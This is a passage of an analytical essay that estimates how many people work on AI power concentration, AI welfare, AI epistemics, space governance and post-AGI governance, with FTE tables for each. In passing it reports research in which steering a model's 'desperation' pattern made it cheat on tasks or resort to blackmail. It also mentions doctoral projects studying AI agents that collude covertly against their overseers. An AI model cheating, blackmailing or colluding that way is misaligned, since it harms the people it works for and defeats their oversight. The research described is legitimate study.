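| Five other organisations in Hadshar's footnote | 5 to 15 | a tenth to a third | 0.5 to 5 |
| Gradual disempowerment (ACS and others) | 3 to 10 | a third to a half | 1 to 5 |
| Intelligence curse (Drago and Laine) | 2 | half to all | 1 to 2 |
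| Stead and Hobbs | 2 | half to all | 1 to 2 |
| Individuals elsewhere | 5 to 10 | a tenth to a half | 0.5 to 5 |
| Total | 23 to 56 | | 6.5 to 29.5 |

The last row before the total covers people like Alex Kastner, who wrote a scenario in which the head of an AI company quietly takes over the world. The number is a guess, and some of these people may work for an organisation listed above it.

The headcount of 23 to 56 agrees with Hadshar's "a few dozen". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because half the rows come from her own footnotes and reading list, and anyone guessing the staff of the five organisations already knows the expected answer. The count is more useful for FTE, for which she gives no figure. It gives roughly 7 to 30 FTE, about half the headcount or less. The LessWrong writer's dozen falls inside this range, although a dozen full-time people plus, say, two dozen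 part-timers working one day a week would come to about 17 FTE.

Hadshar's reading list allows another rough check. It includes 21 named authors and interviewees, and four of the works have other authors she doesn't name, so the full list would also run to a few dozen people. Not all of them work on power concentration now. Some wrote one relevant paper, and others mainly do something else, such as auditing models for hidden objectives. Only Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote the paper on coups, appear more than once. The field may consist of a few dozen occasional contributors and a much smaller number of people who return to the subject repeatedly.

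The figures have probably risen since late 2025, when the only public grant round that Hadshar knew of was worth $4 million. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on 1 February 2026, offered contracts, seed funding, introductions to funders and help in setting up projects. It encouraged people to apply even if they lacked the right expertise or had no concrete idea. Coefficient Giving offered money for career changes. Neither organisation has said how many people took up the work as a result. Twenty newcomers would increase this field by a third or more, though they would be a small addition to alignment.

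### Who is outside the count

Hadshar's estimate deliberately leaves out work against concentrated power in general. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours explains that it wrote a new article, framed differently from its older one on totalitarianism, to focus on the scenarios it thinks most likely to be severe and urgent, all of which involve using AI to concentrate power.

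The case for the narrow scope rests on the claim that extreme power concentration works differently from the familiar kind. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, which limits how far they can go against what most people will accept. She expects AI workforces to remove that limit. If AI stayed at its present level for good, she said, she would worry only about moderate concentration, within the range that history has already seen. Most existing safeguards rely on soldiers being able to refuse orders and workers being able to strike. Breaking up a cloud company under antitrust law helps with the familiar problem, but it does not stop a general from commanding an army of machines that always obey.

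Stead and Hobbs's definition can be used to test borderline cases. They call a risk extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, if that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and if the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A campaign against an AI company's market share bears on the first condition and perhaps the second, but rarely has much to do with the third.

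Counts of people working on alignment exclude programmers who fix ordinary software bugs, even though their work also makes computers do what people intend. A count for power concentration that included every competition lawyer and election monitor would therefore not be comparable with those counts.

But the field's boundary is much less sharp than the count suggests, even on Hadshar's own account. She told the podcast that she expects messier dynamics, "more continuous with today's world", to matter alongside military power grabs. These include money, which already buys political influence, and the public's ability to understand what is going on. Campaigners who work on lobbying, surveillance or media ownership deal with early forms of both. Lamerton mentions several such groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project press for limits on surveillance,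 while Issue One and Public Citizen track what technology companies spend on politics. Such groups know how to campaign for some of the remedies that 80,000 Hours proposes, like stronger protection for whistleblowers and compulsory transparency.

A second group falls between the two scopes because it works on AI and power but mostly on today's companies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says in *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the hands of the largest technology companies. JRF's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* describes a workshop on how to check dominant actors, held for AI experts from government, civil society, the media, universities and elsewhere. These people may never use the phrase "extreme power concentration", and Hadshar's estimate presumably leaves them out.

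How much this matters depends on how far ordinary work reduces the extreme risk. If 10,000 people worldwide work on competition law, civil liberties and political corruption, and 1% of their work also makes an AI-enabled takeover by a few people less likely, they contribute 100 FTE, over three times the top of the narrow range. At 0.1%, they contribute 10 FTE, comparable to the whole specialised field. Nobody has estimated this share. Gavin Leech's argument about academic work on AI safety has the same weakness, because its result also depends on a small percentage of a very large number.

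The narrow figure is the right one to compare with the strict alignment count, and the people at AI Now and similar organisations are best shown on a separate line. The narrow figure will still miss some relevant work. 80,000 Hours advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind in other jobs instead of working on it directly, partly because a clumsy attempt could give ideas to the wrong people. An official who follows this advice and rewrites a procurement contract so that no single person can command a ministry's AI systems will not appear in any count.

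## Counting the people who work on AI welfare

AI welfare also has one main published estimate, worded much like Hadshar's for power concentration. In *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, 80,000 Hours writes that as of early 2024 it was aware of "maybe only a few dozen people" working on the issue with a focus on the most impactful questions. Almost the same sentence appears further down, dated "mid-2024". People in this area often speak of digital minds, meaning AI systems that share at least some important features with animal minds, whether or not they feel anything.

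Both versions of the sentence lead to the same note, which contains no list and no method. It only explains that the estimate leaves out the many scholars in philosophy and related fields who study consciousness and the brain but not the questions that 80,000 Hours most wants answered. The estimate is an insider count with a narrow scope, and it is a headcount, since the article says that some people work mainly on this problem while others combine it with AI policy, misuse or catastrophic risk.

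The article mentions that Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, launched in October 2024, so 80,000 Hours must have edited it after mid-2024. But the estimate stayed the same, and the article still had the same wording in March 2026. The figure is now more than two years old and predates Eleos and several other organisations in the field.

*Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) gives a newer figure of "likely fewer than 50 full-time workers". Noah Birnbaum wrote it in January 2026, a few months after attending an Eleos conference on AI consciousness and welfare. He says his confidence is medium and lists the number of people in the area among his open questions. He also recommends the 80,000 Hours article, so his figure may be partly based on the older one.

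The same post also suggests that the true number could be well below 50. Birnbaum thinks that probably about as many people work on insect welfare as on digital minds, and somebody had told him that insect welfare had 10 to 15 full-time people. He doubts that number, and says elsewhere that insect welfare may have fewer people. Still, 50 looks like a ceiling, and using it as a middle estimate will probably overstate the size of the field.

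### Organisations and named staff

The best source for a new count is the Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers research, jobs and events in the area. It started in January 2026 with *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026), and further issues came out in March and June. The issues list many people and organisations but no staff totals, so a count also has to rely on staff profiles, job advertisements and guesses.

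Eleos AI Research is the easiest organization to count. Its leaders are Robert Long (executive director), Rosie Campbell (managing director), Dillon Plunkett (chief scientist) and Patrick Butlin (senior research lead). *Eleos AI Research*, a page on the job-listing site Built In, also puts its staff at four, but it classes all four as product and technical staff, which hardly fits a group led by philosophers and a managing director. In June 2026 Eleos was advertising for research scientists, and that month's Digital Minds Newsletter also mentions a vacancy for a head of operations. The low estimate is therefore four people, and the high estimate is nine, which allows for three research scientists, the head of operations and one more colleague.

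Staff at New York University's (NYU) Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy divide their time between AI and other work, so each named person counts as less than one FTE. According to its *Research Agenda*, the centre studies nonhuman minds with a special focus on invertebrates and AI systems, so a good part of its work concerns animals such as insects. Its director, Jeff Sebo, is also an associate professor of environmental studies and runs a second centre, on environmental and animal protection, according to LawAI's *Jeff Sebo*. In 2024 the centre's team page also listed a researcher, Toni Sims, and a coordinator, Sofia Fogel, who also held posts at two other animal-related programmes. The March 2026 issue of the newsletter, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, lists two vacancies at the centre, one full time and one part time. That makes three to five people, who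 together spend perhaps a third to a half of their time on AI.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also works on animal welfare and global health, has a team called the AI Cognition Initiative, which built the Digital Consciousness Model. The model scores AI systems against more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 theories of consciousness. Derek Shiller is the lead researcher, but some of the other contributors are outside collaborators, so a list of authors would overstate the staff. The Sentience Institute studies how the public thinks about AI systems and their moral standing. Three of its researchers, Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis, wrote a report in early 2026. Some of the institute's work is closer to ordinary research on how people use chatbots.

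Two organisations are new in 2026. Lucius Caviola, one of the newsletter's writers, launched Cambridge Digital Minds, which runs a fellowship and an online course and studies what societies should do about digital minds. Cameron Berg founded Reciprocal Research to do experiments on AI consciousness. Two others mostly support the field. PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, produces a podcast and helps run the Cambridge programmes. Sentient Futures organises conferences on both animals and AI.

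Anthropic is the only AI company known to employ people specifically to work on AI welfare. It hired Kyle Fish as an AI welfare researcher, and Arb Research's review found a model welfare team there. The low estimate counts only Fish, and the high estimate counts a team of five. Anthropic also hired the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written about the moral status of AI, but he helped to write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, which is a much wider job. At Google DeepMind, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel have written about the politics of AI consciousness, and Joel Leibo about AI personhood. AE Studio, a technology company, has started research on AI welfare, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety has published a paper on how far models behave as though things can go well or badly for them. None of this shows that anybody at these other organisations works on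 AI welfare full time.

Most of the remaining people are at universities. Philosophers who have written on how to treat AI systems include Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics, Bradford Saad and Andreas Mogensen at Oxford, Eric Schwitzgebel, Adam Bradley, Simon Goldstein and Leonard Dung. They also teach and write about other subjects. Birch's book on sentience, for example, covers humans and other animals as well as AI. A cautious estimate for this group is 10 people, or 25 to allow for lawyers, psychologists and doctoral students whom the newsletter mentions once or not at all.

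| Group | People in scope | Share of their time | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleos | 4 to 9 | all | 4 to 9 |
| NYU centre | 3 to 5 | a third to a half | 1 to 2.5 |
| Rethink Priorities | 2 to 5 | half to all | 1 to 5 |
| Sentience Institute | 3 | half to all | 1.5 to 3 |
| Cambridge Digital Minds | 2 to 4 | half to all | 1 to 4 |
| Reciprocal Research | 1 to 3 | all | 1 to 3 |
| PRISM and Sentient Futures | 2 to 6 | a quarter to a half | 0.5 to 3 |
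| Anthropic | 1 to 5 | all | 1 to 5 |
| Google DeepMind, AE Studio, Center for AI Safety | 5 to 12 | a tenth to a half | 0.5 to 6 |
| Other university researchers | 10 to 25 | a fifth to a half | 2 to 12.5 |
| Total | 33 to 77 | | 13.5 to 53 |

The shares and most of the high figures are judgements. The universities account for about a quarter of the gap between the low and high totals, and asking twenty philosophers how they spend their week could narrow it considerably. Only six people in the table, the four at Eleos plus Fish and Berg, have posts clearly devoted to AI welfare alone. Another half a dozen probably come close.

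The total of roughly 14 to 53 FTE is consistent with Birnbaum's "fewer than 50". It is about twice the range for power concentration, 6.5 to 29.5 FTE, which came from the same kind of table. Part of the difference may be that people working on AI welfare are easier to find, because the field has organisations that do nothing else and a newsletter that lists them.

New organisations do not always bring new people into the field. When 80,000 Hours listed researchers to contact, Butlin was at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and Carlsmith was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both were already working on the subject, so their moves to Eleos and Anthropic added nobody to the field, although they may have increased the time they can spend on it. Campbell is a clearer gain because she previously worked on policy at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell*. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*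 describes a similar move from a postdoctoral post in a laboratory that studies subjective experience. The headcount could therefore have risen slowly since 2024 while FTE rose faster.

The table leaves out trainees, as McAleese's 2025 list does, though there are now quite a few. The Future Impact Group, MATS and SPAR run fellowships or mentoring on the subject, and a large funding call in 2025 from the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview Philanthropy coordinates, has brought in more. Most of these positions are part time and last a few months. Twenty fellows working half time for half a year would add up to 5 FTE over the year. The mentors mostly come from the organisations in the table.

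The table also omits people who publish in other languages. In March 2026 the World Academy for Artificial Consciousness held a conference in Shenzhen where participants discussed legal governance and ethical norms for conscious machines. Some of them presumably work on AI welfare in the sense used here.

### Attendance and survey numbers

The largest number people quote for the field is about 150, the attendance at the first Eleos conference. Birnbaum, the source of the figure, adds that there are far fewer full-time equivalents. He went partly to find out how other people were thinking about strategy, and such conferences attract many people with similar reasons. Eleos invites AI researchers, philosophers, neuroscientists, policymakers and anyone else who takes the subject seriously.

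Conference attendance is weak evidence of how much people work on AI welfare during the rest of the year. Eleos planned a three-day second conference for September 2026. If 150 people attend for all three days, they spend 450 days on AI welfare in total, about as much as two full-time people work in a year. Converting 150 attendees to FTE requires knowing what share of their working time they spend on AI welfare, which nobody has published. At an average of 10%, they would make up 15 FTE, and at 25%, about 38. Both results are within the range in the table, but so many other assumptions would also fit that the agreement is very weak evidence for the range.

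Other events have the same problem. About 80 people came to the NYU centre's summit in April 2026, but its subject was nonhumans in general, including animals. Sentient Futures brought together more than 120 mentors and mentees for 50 projects, only some of which were about AI consciousness and welfare. The attendance figures also can't be added together, because the same people go to several events. Long, Shiller and Berg all spoke at the Sentient Futures summit in February, and Berg spoke again in London in May. This overlap among speakers is weak evidence that the core of the field is small.

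*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, who were asked in February and March 2025 when conscious computer systems might arrive and what would follow. Caviola and Saad recruited beyond digital minds research because "very few researchers currently specialize in digital minds", so 67 is not an estimate of the field's size. Of the 67, 18 were digital minds researchers, 18 were experts in AI research and policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 were professional forecasters, and 4 chose "no specific expertise".

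The 18 are more useful than the 67 because they give a floor for early 2025: at least 18 people were involved enough in the subject to count as researchers in it and also answered a long questionnaire. Counting Caviola and Saad themselves raises the floor to 20. If half of the specialists they approached had taken part, the total would have been about 38, again a few dozen, but this is only an illustration because they do not report how many declined. The survey is also a poor guide to staff at AI companies, since only two of all the participants said they worked in industry. Like the estimate from 80,000 Hours, the 18 is a headcount.

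### Consciousness scientists and philosophers of mind

A broad count would include everyone whose ordinary work bears on whether an AI system could have experiences, which would raise the number from dozens to at least hundreds. Avi Parrack and Štěpán Los's *Digital Minds*, a reading guide updated in May 2026, lists academic centres at Sussex, Florida Atlantic, Princeton and University College London, but such centres mostly study human and animal minds. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 166 people at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and a 2020 survey in which more than 1,000 professional philosophers gave their view on whether AI systems were or would be conscious. Both figures are sample sizes, and the second includes people who study ethics, logic or the history of philosophy and may not have thought about AI beyond answering the question.

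Funding suggests a similar scale. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience research into how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. If one researcher with equipment costs $300,000 a year, $60 million a year would pay for 200 people, about four times the high estimate for the whole of AI welfare.

How much such research contributes to AI welfare depends on the share that carries over, as it did for Leech's academics and the antitrust lawyers. If 2,000 people worldwide work on consciousness science and the philosophy of mind, and 1% of their work helps to decide how to treat AI systems, they contribute 20 FTE, which is comparable to the specialised field. If the share is 5%, they contribute 100 FTE, more than the specialists. The overlap may be larger here than in the other two cases, because a test for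 consciousness in patients or animals could be a starting point for a test in machines. But 80,000 Hours leaves these scholars out because, it says, they have often not focused on the questions most relevant to action.

Some people fall between the specialists and this large group because they mostly study consciousness in general but also write about AI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won a prize in 2025 for an essay arguing against the possibility of conscious AI on current lines, and the philosopher Ned Block gave the keynote at the NYU summit. Their conclusions should not affect whether they count, since AI welfare includes work on whether AI systems have interests at all. Counting only those who think the answer may be yes would measure support for an opinion. The time they spend on AI should matter, but for most of them it is probably too little to change the total much.

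People who try to build conscious machines are a different case. The California Institute for Machine Consciousness held an assembly in May 2026 with more than 50 speakers, and the start-up Eon Systems has connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive says the company keeps each simulation as short as possible, partly out of caution about what the fly might be experiencing. That is a welfare precaution, but the engineers' job is to emulate brains, so counting them as AI welfare workers would be like counting an AI company's whole staff as alignment researchers because the company has a safety policy.

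The narrow range of 14 to 53 FTE is the right one to compare with the strict alignment count. Birnbaum's comparison is mismatched because he compares a narrow count of fewer than 50 people with a broad count of "a few thousand" full-time AI safety researchers, several times the number on McAleese's technical list.

### Overlap with the alignment count

Adding AI welfare to McAleese's total of about 1,100 counts few people twice, because his two tables contain hardly any groups that work on it. Three rows of the welfare table could overlap with his. Cambridge Digital Minds started after he made his list, but a newer version could include its staff because it belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, to which he gave 25 FTE. At Anthropic he counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, which may or may not include the welfare researchers.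 The third row covers people at Google DeepMind, AE Studio and the Center for AI Safety, some of whom also do safety research. Even if all three rows overlapped completely, the double count would be 15 FTE at their high values, less than 2% of his total.

People whose work serves both alignment and welfare are harder to count. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team identified 171 patterns inside one of its models that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail, and strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. The results are relevant to welfare because they concern states that might matter to the model, and to alignment because they help predict when it will misbehave. The welfare table leaves the team out because it is already in the alignment count.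 If ten interpretability researchers spent a tenth of their time on questions of this kind, reclassifying that time would move 1 FTE from alignment to AI welfare. That would noticeably increase the welfare total, for which the low estimate is 13.5, but would hardly change the alignment total of several hundred.

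## Counting the people who work on AI epistemics and post-AGI governance

AI epistemics and post-AGI governance have even fewer published figures than power concentration or AI welfare. 80,000 Hours says that for many risks from AI other than loss of control "the number is in the tens", but it doesn't name the risks. Nobody seems to have published a headcount for AI epistemics, or for post-AGI governance as a whole. Space governance, one part of post-AGI governance, has two estimates by people who know the field.

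### AI epistemics has targets but no headcount

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, September 2025) has the closest thing to an estimate for AI epistemics, a remark that "only a handful of projects" are building the tools it recommends. These include both epistemic tools, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasting systems, and coordination tools, which might search for a deal that both sides of a negotiation could accept, or check that a country is keeping to a treaty without exposing its other secrets. A handful of projects could employ ten people or sixty, depending on team size.

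Qureshi would like to see "perhaps a few hundred more people" in the area, which is a target rather than a headcount. The current number is probably well below that, since Qureshi also calls the field small, says there are few concrete job opportunities, and advises people to consider founding their own project.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets a higher target. It argues that perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on AI tools, and that the share could easily pass half by the time the tools matter a great deal. Of the 1,100 people on McAleese's two lists, 30% would be 330, which is close to Qureshi's few hundred. But the existential-risk field also includes people who work on pandemics and nuclear war, so the actual target is larger. The target also covers tools aimed at one particular risk, such as systems that automate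 alignment research or screen orders for dangerous viruses. People who automate alignment research belong in the alignment count, so the 30% is not a target for epistemics alone, or an estimate of how many people work on it today.

### A count from projects and fellowships

Without a list of organisations, a count has to start from the "handful" of projects. If that means five to eight projects with two to five people each, they employ 10 to 40 people.

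Fellowships also add to the count. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and aimed to get researchers and engineers started on AI tools for coordination and epistemics. If 30 people took part, they added about 7 FTE to the 2025 total, since 12 weeks is 23% of a year. A count made in August would have included all 30 as full-time workers, while one made in November would have included only those who had carried on. In a field this small, a single summer programme can double the figure for a few weeks, so the count needs a date as well as a scope.

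A count at the end of 2026 should include only the fellows who still do this work. If there were 10 to 30 fellows and a quarter to a half of them continued, the fellowship added 3 to 15 people. Qureshi's article came out before the fellowship ended, so its "handful" probably doesn't include the projects that fellows started afterward.

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds doctoral students who study how AI systems and people can cooperate. It chose 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*), up from 177 applications for its first cohort the year before (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). The rise of about a third suggests that interest is growing, but only one applicant in 17 got a place, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many people do the work.

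It is also unclear how many of the 14 belong in this count. One will study the circuits inside models that let AI agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents that probe for collusion. Both projects are about AI systems conspiring against their overseers, which is closer to misalignment than to helping people decide well. A student who designed an AI mediator for trade talks would clearly be in scope. The low estimate assumes that three of the 14 do in-scope work. The high estimate assumes seven, plus another seven from the 2025 cohort.

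A few people work out which tools would be worth building. Forethought has published a series of design sketches, and Lukas Finnveden has written a list of project ideas. Finnveden, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, is already counted under power concentration, so this count should include only the time he spends on epistemics.

Some people would not appear on any list of organisations. In March 2026 Forethought published *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list of projects it would like somebody to start. One reader commented that they were already working on tools and a platform for collective epistemics. There must be others, and with AI systems that can write most of the code, one person can build a working tool without joining an organisation or applying for a grant.

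| Group | People in scope | Share of their time | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams building the tools | 10 to 40 | all | 10 to 40 |
| Fellows who carried on after 2025 | 3 to 15 | all | 3 to 15 |
| Cooperative AI doctoral students | 3 to 14 | half to all | 1.5 to 14 |
| Researchers who plan and propose tools | 3 to 8 | a tenth to a half | 0.3 to 4 |
| Staff who run fellowships and support projects | 2 to 5 | a quarter to a half | 0.5 to 2.5 |
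| Individuals elsewhere | 5 to 15 | a tenth to a half | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| Total | 26 to 97 | | 16 to 83 |

This table is the weakest so far because its only firm number is the 14 doctoral students, whereas the tables for power concentration and AI welfare start from named people at named organisations. The result agrees with "in the tens", but the range is too wide for that agreement to mean much. Uncertainty about the size of the project teams accounts for 30 of the 67 FTE between the low and high totals, so the first step towards a better estimate would be to find out which projects there are and how many people they employ. The organisations that fund them could probably provide this information quickly.

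The table also leaves out people who study how AI systems distort what users believe. An engineer who trains a model to stop flattering its users is working on epistemics in a plain sense. But AI companies do this work during post-training, and whether to include such engineers in the alignment count is already disputed.

### Commercial tools and research on misinformation

The scope rule behind the table excludes two much larger groups.

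One group builds tools for reasoning and decision-making because there is a market for them. Qureshi considers the objection that companies will develop these tools anyway, and concedes that it is partly right. Large AI companies already offer research assistants that read hundreds of sources and write a report, and trading firms have a financial reason to pay for good forecasts. Qureshi suggests that people who want to do good look for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as forecasts on questions with no financial value or tools for ethical reasoning.

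That advice can also serve as a rule for whom to count. It would exclude an engineer who builds a forecasting model for a hedge fund and include one who builds a public website with forecasts about AI policy. Without the rule, product teams at AI companies would add hundreds of people to the count. The rule is harder to apply to general products. In March 2026, Forethought expected AI "chiefs of staff", agents that run a person's diary, correspondence and errands, to become widespread within a year or two. It wants somebody to build one that helps users act on their more considered preferences. That product might look the same as a commercial assistant from the outside, so anyone relying on the company's website would have to guess whether to count the people building it.

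The other group is people who work on misinformation, including psychologists who study why false stories spread, political scientists, staff of fact-checking organisations, and social media teams that decide what to remove or label. Some of them now spend much of their time on AI-generated text, images and video. Counting all of them would greatly increase the estimate. If there were 400 fact-checking organisations worldwide with five staff each, they alone would employ 2,000 people, which is 24 times the top of the range in the table and 125 times the bottom.

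There is a case for including human fact-checkers in the count. Forethought argues that the most useful epistemic tools will work by changing incentives, since politicians and commentators will make fewer misleading claims if they know that software will check every claim and that anyone can look up their record. Fact-checkers have been trying to create the same incentives for years. They know which corrections the public ignores and how the people they correct respond, and their past verdicts are the obvious data for training and testing an AI checker. Curating such data is one of the jobs that Qureshi recommends.

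The main reason for leaving them out is speed. Qureshi argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so that decisions which used to take years would have to take months. A newsroom team that checks a few dozen claims a week does useful work, but it can't keep up with that pace, and most of its members aren't trying to. The narrow rule therefore includes a fact-checker who helps to build an automated system but excludes a colleague who checks speeches by hand. That line is hard to draw, and a reader who thinks it arbitrary can use a broad figure, but should compare it with an equally broad one for alignment.

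### Ten to fifteen names, three full-time jobs

Space governance covers the rules and institutions for human activity in space, from preventing satellite collisions to deciding who owns asteroids. In 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) estimated that 400 to 500 people work on it directly, including academics, company strategists and the staff of national and international agencies. He thought that fewer than five people were researching it from a longtermist view, which treats shaping the very long-run future as a moral priority. Together they might amount to no more than one full-time researcher.

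So the same writer gave two counts for the same subject on the same day, and the broad one was at least 80 times as large as the narrow one. No other area has a pair of figures that isolates the effect of scope so well. Dividing the 400 to 500 by the single FTE would overstate the gap, at a factor of 400 or more, because it compares a headcount with an FTE.

Both figures are probably almost five years old, and nothing indicates that anyone has redone the counts. 80,000 Hours has updated parts of the article, which now gives the number of satellites in low orbit as of mid-2025. But one of its notes still lists Moorhouse as working at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024.

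Jordan Stone later estimated in an online comment that work on space governance from a longtermist perspective adds up to about three people full time. He wrote that lists of everyone who does this work tend to contain about 10 to 15 names, and he was about 90% sure that he knew of everybody. Stone is a visiting scholar at Forethought and studied astrobiology as a doctoral student, according to Forethought's *Jordan Stone*.

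Three FTE spread over 15 people is a fifth of each person's time, or one day a week. Spread over ten people, it is a day and a half. The time is unlikely to be split so evenly. Suppose a list has 12 names. One person works on space governance full time, three spend two days a week on it, and eight spend half a day. That makes 1 + (3 × 0.4) + (8 × 0.1) = 3 FTE. If the full-time person leaves, the list loses a twelfth of its names and the field loses a third of its work. If all eight occasional contributors leave, the list loses two thirds of its names and the field loses about a quarter of its work. Someone who saw only the lists would think the second loss was larger.

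The difference between counting names and counting FTE also affects comparisons with alignment. McAleese's technical safety list has 604 FTE, which is 40 to 60 times the 10 to 15 names in longtermist space governance and about 200 times the field's 3 FTE. Only the second ratio compares FTE with FTE, and it still includes the people on McAleese's list who work on misuse.

Stone doesn't share the lists without permission from the people on them, so outsiders can't check the entries. His estimate is still better than most insider counts because he worked from actual lists, gives both a headcount and an FTE figure, and says how sure he is that nobody is missing. His confidence is believable because the field is small and, he says, newcomers usually contact Moorhouse, who introduces them to the others.

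Comparing Moorhouse's fewer than five people with Stone's 10 to 15 suggests that the field has at least doubled since 2022, but it did not grow steadily. In *Space Governance is not a cause area*, from February 2025, Stone recalls that effective altruists founded several space governance organisations, and that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave money to such projects, contributed to their decline. As far as he could tell, many of the people moved to AI safety or to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Some of them may well be in McAleese's tables now, so a list of space governance workers that nobody has updated since 2022 would count them twice.

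### Space governance at the end of 2026

In March 2026 Forethought was running a six-month fellowship on space governance, with three full-time scholars and another one or two FTE of support and research, some of it from experts in space law. The total of 4 to 5 FTE is more than Stone's estimate for the whole field. The fellowship may not have added many new names to the lists, though. If two of the scholars were already listed and had been working on space governance one day a week, the three scholars would have added one name and 2.6 FTE.

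The fellowship has since ended. Stone announced in *jordanstone's quick takes* that he and Chase Hamilton are turning the work into a separate organisation and are looking for people to join. It will study topics such as data centres in orbit and military activity beyond Earth orbit, and will try to interest the existing space policy community in longer-term questions. He expects Forethought to do less research on space as a result. Forethought's affiliates and the new organisation's founders will overlap for a while, so adding the two staff lists together would count Stone twice.

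If the new organisation has two to five people who spend half to all of their time on it, it contributes 1 to 5 FTE. The other 8 to 13 people on the lists contribute about 1 to 3 FTE if they spend a tenth to a quarter of their time on the field. Longtermist space governance therefore has about 2 to 8 FTE at the end of 2026. The top of that range depends on recruits the organisation may not have found yet.

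Motive may not be a good way to separate these people from the other 400 to 500. Much of the wider field deals with debris, traffic and anti-satellite weapons, which have little to do with who owns the solar system, but some of it does deal with ownership. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws on private rights to space resources, and a United Nations committee has a working group on the legal side of extracting them. A diplomat in that group may do more to settle who can own an asteroid than a researcher who writes about the next billion years, whatever the diplomat's motive.

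In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill gives a reason to count the two groups separately. He thinks that proposals for governing expansion into space could prove popular if people discussed them seriously, but that the relevant parties don't, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion almost impossible within 10 to 30 years. A lawyer who assumes that mining will stay small has no reason to suggest the kind of clause MacAskill has in mind, such as one making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. But MacAskill also wants norms for small-scale mining that would still work at a large scale, which the wider field could supply. If Stone's organisation persuades a dozen space lawyers to spend a day a week on such questions, the narrow count will rise by 2.4 FTE without anybody changing jobs.

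### Forethought's staff

Post-AGI governance needs a different scope rule from the other areas because the people who write about it define it broadly. MacAskill's essay covers preventing autocracy, the governance of projects to build superintelligence, space resources, laws that expire unless renewed, ways to slow down an intelligence explosion, and the values that AI systems should have. A count of everyone who works on that agenda would include the whole field of power concentration and part of alignment. This section therefore counts people under the other areas first and includes only their remaining time under post-AGI governance.

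The rule affects Forethought more than any other organisation. McAleese estimated in his 2025 list that it had 8 FTE, and its staff page had 14 names in November 2026. That would be growth of roughly 75% in just over a year, though the comparison is inexact because the second figure is a headcount. The growth is still notable for an organisation that started in mid-2024 with the stated aim of staying small.

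Forethought's staff work on nearly every area in this subject. Its *Research on how to navigate the transition*, on the funding site Manifund, lists likely topics for 2026, including AI character and follow-up work on AI-enabled coups. AI character means the dispositions that developers should give a model, such as when it should refuse to help somebody seize power. Work on it could count as alignment, because it concerns what developers intend, or as post-AGI governance, because it concerns how systems should behave in a society that depends on them.

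MacAskill's own work is similarly mixed. The articles listed in Forethought's *William MacAskill* for January to April 2026 include several about an international project to build AGI, one about world government and two about AI character. He wrote the one on world government with Hadshar, part of whose time is already included in the power-concentration count.

The power concentration count includes 1 to 3.5 of Forethought's 14 FTE, which leaves 10.5 to 13 for everything else. That remainder includes AI character, tools for reasoning, and proposals for making deals with misaligned AI systems, though the last of these belongs under misalignment. A quarter to three fifths of the total staff time, or 3.5 to 8.4 FTE, seems a reasonable range for post-AGI governance itself. This range includes a share of the managers and operations staff, because the alignment count can also include them.

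### AI rights, lock-in and the economics of full automation

Most researchers on AI rights are already in the AI welfare table, but some arguments for rights aren't about welfare. MacAskill writes that giving AI systems economic rights, such as a right to be paid for their work, would improve their position from their own point of view and so reduce their incentive to take over. He also writes that having to pay AI systems could slow down an intelligence explosion. A law professor who drafts a contract law for AI agents might therefore be working on misalignment, AI welfare and post-AGI governance in one article. The professor should be counted once, in the area the work mainly serves, or have their time divided among the three. The table allows for three to eight such people who are missing from the welfare count.

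Value lock-in adds no one to the count, because Formation Research is the only organisation on McAleese's list that specialises in it, and all of its staff's time is already counted under power concentration.

Economists who study full automation are the hardest group to count, because they work in ordinary economics departments and their articles look like any others on growth or wages. The count includes economists who model what happens to wages, taxes and ownership when machines can do every job. It excludes the far larger number who do work such as measuring how chatbots affect employment in call centres, although the first group may have no other data to work from. The figure of 5 to 20 people for the first group is a guess, and so is the estimate of how much time they spend on this work.

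| Group | People | Share of their time | FTE | People already counted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
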